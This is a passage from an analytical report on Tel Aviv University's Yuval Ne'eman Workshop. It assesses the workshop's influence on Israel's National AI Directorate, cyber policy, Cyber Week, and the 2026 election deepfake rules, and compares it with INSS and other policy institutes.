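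Events supported Ben-Israel and Matania's prediction that money would be used badly without a central authority, since much of it went unused. It is less certain that a directorate would have done better in 2020, because it would have faced the same elections and Finance Ministry.

### The Nagel committee and the National AI Directorate

By 2025, Netanyahu and officials in the Finance Ministry's Accountant General's office had fallen out with Telem. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* (August 2026) reports that they and Yossi Shelley, director general of the Prime Minister's Office, decided to create a directorate after all. They then brought in Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general and former head of the National Security Council, to prepare a master plan. The Jerusalem Post dates the launch of his committee to April 2025 and its report to August 4.

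The committee proposed NIS 25 billion over five years, two and a half times the 2020 request. About NIS 18 billion would pay for a state-owned supercomputer with some 60,000 processors. The Finance Ministry had done no work on where the money would come from. The committee's members included former army and intelligence officers and two computer science professors. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* reported in July 2025 that the Innovation Authority, the Science Ministry and the higher education budgeting committee were only consulted. Critics disliked this arrangement, but it meant that the institutions that had fought the directorate in 2019 could not do so from inside the committee.

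The Prime Minister's Office announced the National AI Directorate in autumn 2025; J-Wire's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026) gives the date as October 12. Its head is Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general who commanded the army's visual intelligence unit. The office made the directorate responsible for national AI strategy, advice to ministries on regulation, and computing infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post compared the move with the 2014 cyber announcement and warned of a similar fight over authority, this time with the National Cyber Directorate.

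The government approved a preliminary work plan in May 2026 and a national AI program on June 16, eight years after Netanyahu first ordered a plan. The program set a goal of 100,000 processors for AI in Israel and provided for a quantum computer, a national AI institute, and a way to plan for changes in the labour market, Israel National News reported.

Two months later, Globes found little substance in the announcement. The Directorate's plan included 30 hours of AI lessons a year for eighth and ninth graders and a scheme to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, three of whom had committed to return, but it had no itemized budget. At $135,000 each, 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors would cost $13.5 billion. The country's only civilian supercomputer had about 4,000 processors, and officials were reportedly willing to settle for 3,000–6,000 more for government and universities, while private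 companies bought the rest.

The Directorate had 20 employees and a 2026 budget of NIS 3 billion, whereas the government had approved roughly NIS 1 billion for several years of Telem's program. But it was already duplicating other agencies' work. It published a quantum computing tender although the government had put the Innovation Authority in charge of that field, and Finance Ministry officials complained that the Directorate and Telem were both responsible for buying processors. The anonymous critic of 2019 had predicted such conflicts.

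The Israel Innovation Authority and the Directorate have also cooperated to some extent. In *Launching a request for comments from parties in the tech ecosystem*, the authority invited companies to help the two bodies write an AI strategy for the technology industry. The Directorate's executives hoped for NIS 5 billion after the 2026 election, but Globes wrote that there was no guarantee the Directorate would survive in the same form under the next government.

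### Delayed influence or a separate decision?

Ben-Israel and Matania had proposed the Directorate and had wanted it in the same office. Netanyahu had received their draft in 2019, so he knew about the idea. INSS also observed that most of the Nagel committee's recommendations were not new, including the goals of a top-five ranking and a supercomputer among the world's 20 most powerful. Hayadan reported that a version of the national AI program from between the two reports had drawn on the work of both Berry's committee and Ben-Israel and Matania's.

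Still, the resemblance could easily have arisen without the report. The top-five goal was Netanyahu's own. Others had also called for a national AI policy, including INSS in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*. The State Comptroller had recommended stronger central leadership, though under the Innovation Ministry. The quarrel with Telem was the immediate reason for creating the Directorate.

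The government has given the workshop and its 2020 AI report little official recognition. The 2021 resolution approved the Berry committee's recommendations, so the report influenced it only indirectly. The government's announcement of the June 2026 program, as published by Israel National News, credits Netanyahu and the Directorate and does not mention Ben-Israel or the workshop. The comparison between the Nagel plan and the 2020 AI report is INSS's own, and INSS does not suggest that Nagel's committee worked from the report.

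The 2025 decision was therefore probably separate, although the 2020 AI report may have made the idea more familiar. Ben-Israel's work on cyber is a more likely influence. By 2025 Netanyahu had had a cyber agency in his office for more than a decade. He regarded it as a success and did not need a new report to think of copying it. When the AI program passed, he promised to make Israel an AI superpower "just as we did with cyber".

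## The workshop's conferences and its standing beside INSS and other institutes

The workshop has had its most regular contact with people in power through conferences, which it began holding in November 2002. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Past Conferences* (2026) lists 119 events since then, 56 of them before the end of 2010. The total is approximate because the list has nothing for 2011 or 2012, although the workshop called its 2014 cyber conference the fourth annual one, and the list seems to count the 2015 conference twice. It also includes a lunch with a British peer and a party for air force veterans.

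Many of the speakers have been very senior. The program for the first event included Moshe Ya'alon, then the army's chief of staff, and two ministers, Dan Meridor and Shimon Peres. Netanyahu is listed in 2006 and 2008 as leader of the opposition, and as prime minister at the cyber conferences of 2014, 2015 and 2016. In April 2024, six months after the Hamas attack of October 7, the program for an event on how intelligence assessments fail listed six former heads of military intelligence and a former head of the Mossad. Some of the listed speakers may not have attended. The program for an August 2025 conference on the war with Iran still marks the addresses by the army's deputy chief of staff and the head of the Shin Bet as awaiting final approval.

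Several speakers later took charge of national technology policy. Matania spoke in May 2005, more than six years before he became head of the National Cyber Bureau. Nagel chaired a session on rocket defence in 2007, and Berry took part from 2003 onward. The conferences may have helped these people get to know Ben-Israel, but Israel's defence technology circles are small. Matania came from the Defence Ministry directorate that Ben-Israel had run, so the two could easily have met without the workshop.

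### Cyber Week

The workshop hosts Cyber Week jointly with the Blavatnik Center, Tel Aviv University, the National Cyber Directorate and the Foreign Ministry, according to the university's *Cyber Week* page. The page advertises "more than 11,000 attendees from over 100 countries".

The organizers' own figures for December 2025 are much lower. Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week 2025 Conference Report & Highlights* counts 4,500 participants and 422 speakers. *CyberWeek 2025 highlights Israel's role in global cybersecurity* (2025), an article from the Jewish news agency JNS, gives the larger number for the same event, so the gap is not just a difference between years. The larger number could include online viewers, people who registered but did not attend, or visitors to AI Week, which ran alongside. Nobody has published a definition. The lower figure is safer because it comes from a report that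 was written after the event and breaks down who took part.

Cyber Week is closer to a trade fair with a diplomatic program than to a research conference. In that breakdown, high-tech companies supplied 38 percent of participants, government 18 percent, investors 14 percent, the military and finance 12 percent each, and academia only 6 percent. About 1,350 people from government and the military attended, five times the number of academics, and a third of all participants came from abroad.

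Officials use the event to reach this audience. In 2025 Yossi Karadi, the Directorate's head, warned of "no-bullet wars" that would start and end in cyberspace, and a senior American cyber official spoke about Chinese intrusions into critical infrastructure. At the same event, the State Comptroller (2025) announced "significant defects" in Israel's readiness for foreign influence on the 2026 elections.

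On November 10, 2026, a month after sending his AI strategy paper abroad, Karadi warned that Iran was using AI to develop a new offensive cyber capability that could harm countries around the world, according to Israel National News. An attacker needs only one model and one target and can choose when to strike, he said, while a country has to defend many organisations around the clock against attacks made with many different models. He thought the main danger was a long series of attacks that wears a country down faster than it can recover, even if no single attack is decisive.

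He ended by bringing a humanoid robot on stage and asking the audience to imagine a million robots from one manufacturer working in dozens of countries. He warned that a faulty update or a cyber attack could make all of them do the same dangerous thing at once. He used the conference to publicise this warning, but did not credit the workshop with the idea.

### Conferences and decisions

Ministers and officials usually settle a policy before they announce it at a conference. If a workshop event changed a decision, it was probably one held on the same subject shortly before the decision, and a few events fit that description.

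On November 3, 2009, the workshop held a conference, "Space in Israel: Crisis or Opportunity". Peres appointed the space team that month. Hershkowitz, the science minister, had given greetings at a workshop symposium on space in April, so he had some contact with its work. However, the industry had been warning officials for over a year by then, and Hershkowitz did not mention the conference when he later described how the team came about. The conference may have added some pressure, but it was more likely another response to the same crisis.

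The timing of the workshop's conferences is more suggestive of influence on cyber policy. In April 2010, seven months before Netanyahu ordered the cyber task force, the workshop held a day of talks on information warfare. Boaz Dolev, a former director of the government's online services, spoke on "Establishing a Cyber Defense Array for the Government of Israel". The workshop had taken up the subject long before Stuxnet made it popular, as Ben-Israel had lectured on computer warfare at its opening conference in 2002. The 2010 talks may have helped Ben-Israel prepare for the task force, but Tabansky attributes Netanyahu's request to Stuxnet, and the 2011 resolution does not mention the conference.

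Netanyahu and Matania were both on the program of the workshop's cyber conference on September 14, 2014, a week before Netanyahu announced that a civilian agency would defend civilian networks. By then Ben-Israel's second team had already advised Netanyahu to back the Bureau, and that advice explains his decision much better than the conference does.

In other cases the government used the workshop to influence foreigners, which can help Israeli diplomacy without changing Israeli policy. From 2015 the workshop held summits for ambassadors, with speakers from the Foreign Ministry and lectures on cyber by Matania and Ben-Israel. In November 2021, three months after Bennett's government approved its first AI funding, Israel's innovation minister and Slovenia's minister for digital transformation took part in a roundtable.

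### The 2026 elections session

On May 25, 2026, the workshop came closer to giving direct advice when it held a discussion and simulation on AI and the election due that October. Participants worked through three threats: tens of thousands of fake online personas making material go viral, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) meant to lower turnout or damage trust in institutions, and messages tailored to individual voters with leaked data. They recommended that the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, prepare before a crisis, arrange briefings by AI experts and adopt rapid-response procedures.

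The committee had taken up AI months before it acted on the subject that summer. In December 2025, according to Ynet's *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*, it was planning to discuss AI in campaigns and the possible appointment of an AI adviser. Eitan Ginzburg, a lawmaker on the committee, had requested the discussion and wanted compulsory labels on AI-made material. Israelnetz's *Forderung* (2026) reported that on June 21, 2026, the committee asked a Knesset committee for a labelling requirement, with fines of up to about €8,500 or six months in prison.

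The Knesset amended the election propaganda law, and the elections committee published rules under it on July 26 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*). The rules apply to material that viewers could mistake for authentic documentation. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*, a label must stay on screen while the altered content appears, and audio needs a spoken notice at the beginning and end. Noam Sohlberg, the Supreme Court justice who chairs the committee, ordered Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich to delete an AI-generated campaign video that he found too misleading (Israel National News, 2026, *Precedential ruling against AI election ads*).

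The workshop deserves little credit for any of this. Its published recommendations do not include labels, and the committee had an AI adviser on its agenda five months before the session. The workshop's most distinctive suggestion was the rapid-response procedure. After the rules came out, a Jerusalem Post editorial, *Israel must enforce its new election rules*, still called for a "fast, transparent process" for complaints about synthetic media, which suggests that the committee had not adopted one.

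The Israel Democracy Institute, a nonpartisan policy institute, has a better claim. In January 2026 it published Shapira and Lurie's *Safeguarding the Integrity of the 26th Knesset Elections* (2026), a study of the election's risks. On June 21, the day the elections committee asked for labels, the institute sent the same Knesset committee its written *Opinion of IDI on the Election Bill for the Twenty Sixth Knesset* (2026), which included a section on digital campaigning.

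The Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* (2026) goes further and credits the institute's research with securing the labelling requirement. It also says the institute prompted the elections committee to set up a team to monitor digital campaigning, and reports more than 60 meetings in the first half of the year. These claims come from the institute's own fundraising brochure, and Ginzburg had proposed labels before the institute's January study appeared. Still, the institute sent written arguments to the lawmakers handling the bill, and outsiders can compare these with the law, whereas there is only a short summary of the workshop's session.

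Even at Tel Aviv University, others were working on the same problem. *Elections, Digital Platforms, and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, describes a research forum that the center launched with the university's Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation before the election.

### The workshop and INSS

INSS is the most useful comparison because it also studies technology and security and has ties to Tel Aviv University. Its research is much broader, with 28 listed topics ranging from Iran and Gaza to climate and economics. It has its own board of directors, whereas the workshop is a unit of the university. INSS publishes a journal, surveys, short analyses and a numbered series of memoranda, which had reached No. 207 by February 2021.

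| | Workshop | INSS |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Unit of Tel Aviv University | Institute with its own board, linked to the university |
| Known funding | Company sponsorship of Cyber Week | Appeals to supporters |
| Head | Ben-Israel, retired major general | Tamir Hayman, retired major general (director in 2024) |
| Size | Five listed staff, plus affiliated researchers | 28 research topics in five areas |
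| Main output | Conferences and task force reports | Research publications |
| Origin of its AI proposals | Government commission to Ben-Israel and Matania | Team of experts that INSS convened itself |
| Result of those proposals | No government adopted the report; the Berry committee acknowledged part of its work | No known government decision based on them |

The workshop has had more researchers than its current staff list shows. Its conference programs list a head of research in 2018, a head of cyber research in 2019 and several other researchers, mostly working on cyber and information warfare. But its research is much narrower in range than that of INSS.

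The workshop and INSS wrote about national AI policy at almost the same time. In 2019, the year Ben-Israel and Matania took their draft to Netanyahu, INSS convened a team of experts to recommend a policy for Israel. Liran Antebi's memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, followed in February 2021, five months after the 2020 AI report, and made recommendations on research, budgets, infrastructure, staffing, law, regulation and ethics.

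Antebi wrote much more about military uses of AI than Ben-Israel and Matania, whose plan dealt much more with civilian matters. She described how the army divides its AI applications into two main groups. One takes over endless work such as translation and decoding, and the other helps people make decisions or, in some cases, makes them autonomously. She also used autonomous weapons as a test case for the problems of AI in general.

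On the main political question, Antebi took a position close to Ben-Israel and Matania's, arguing that Israel should not leave so important a field to market forces alone. The government followed the Berry committee instead, so INSS had no more visible success than the workshop, even though the prime minister had asked for only one of the two plans.

Antebi's career also connects the two institutions. She spoke at a workshop conference in 2013 as an INSS research fellow. By August 2025 the workshop listed her as a senior visiting researcher, and she was on its program to interview the head of Israel Aerospace Industries about the war with Iran. She joined the workshop after the 2021 memorandum, so credit for it belongs to INSS. INSS researchers have spoken at workshop events since at least 2006, and Hayman was on the program for the 2024 conference on intelligence. When the two institutions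 agree, these contacts may be part of the reason.

INSS has one clear advantage over the workshop in that it can review government technology plans from outside. Its 2025 article on the Nagel committee compared the committee's proposals with the 2020 AI report. The workshop could publish a similar review, but readers would have good reason to discount it because the workshop's head co-wrote one of the plans.

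MIND Israel, another policy organisation, resembles the workshop more closely in its reliance on former officials. Amos Yadlin, who headed military intelligence from 2006 to 2010, founded it and is its president. In 2024 its senior research adviser was Hilla Haddad-Chmelnik, a former director general of the Innovation Ministry. Both were on workshop programs that year. Their careers give MIND Israel good access to government, but access does not show that either organisation has changed a policy.

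The Samuel Neaman Institute, at the Technion in Haifa, also took part in the workshop's early events. Dan Peled, a professor there, chaired a session on defence research in 2004, and the institute's director joined a roundtable on terrorism the next year. These invitations suggest that the workshop was willing to hear from rival institutes, but they don't show which institute had more influence.

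### Independence

The Directorate, which grew out of Ben-Israel's task force, now co-hosts Cyber Week, the workshop's main event. This makes it awkward for the workshop to criticise the Directorate, especially since the state has also funded research at the Blavatnik Center. Company money creates a similar problem. JNS names Google, Microsoft, CyberArk and Check Point among the supporters of Cyber Week 2025, and all of them have a commercial interest in how governments buy and regulate technology.

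The workshop has nevertheless given critics a platform. In November 2007 its program included Ahmad Tibi, an Arab member of the Knesset, on nuclear politics. The following spring it invited the legal adviser of the Association for Civil Rights in Israel and a Greenpeace campaigner against nuclear weapons. In March 2024 Tahila Schwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute was due to speak about Israel's lack of preparation for the digital side of the war, at a conference whose program also included the Directorate's chief spokesperson. The State Comptroller also voiced public criticism in his speech at Cyber Week, although he holds an independent office and did not need the workshop's permission to do so.

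Campaigners for an academic boycott of Israel argue that Israeli universities share responsibility for the army's actions because they carry out research and training for it. Israeli universities have generally replied that a boycott would violate academic freedom and punish scholars for their government's decisions. That reply addresses the boycott but not the complaint about military ties. The workshop clearly has such ties, since a former head of military research runs it and serving officers and arms makers appear throughout its published programs.
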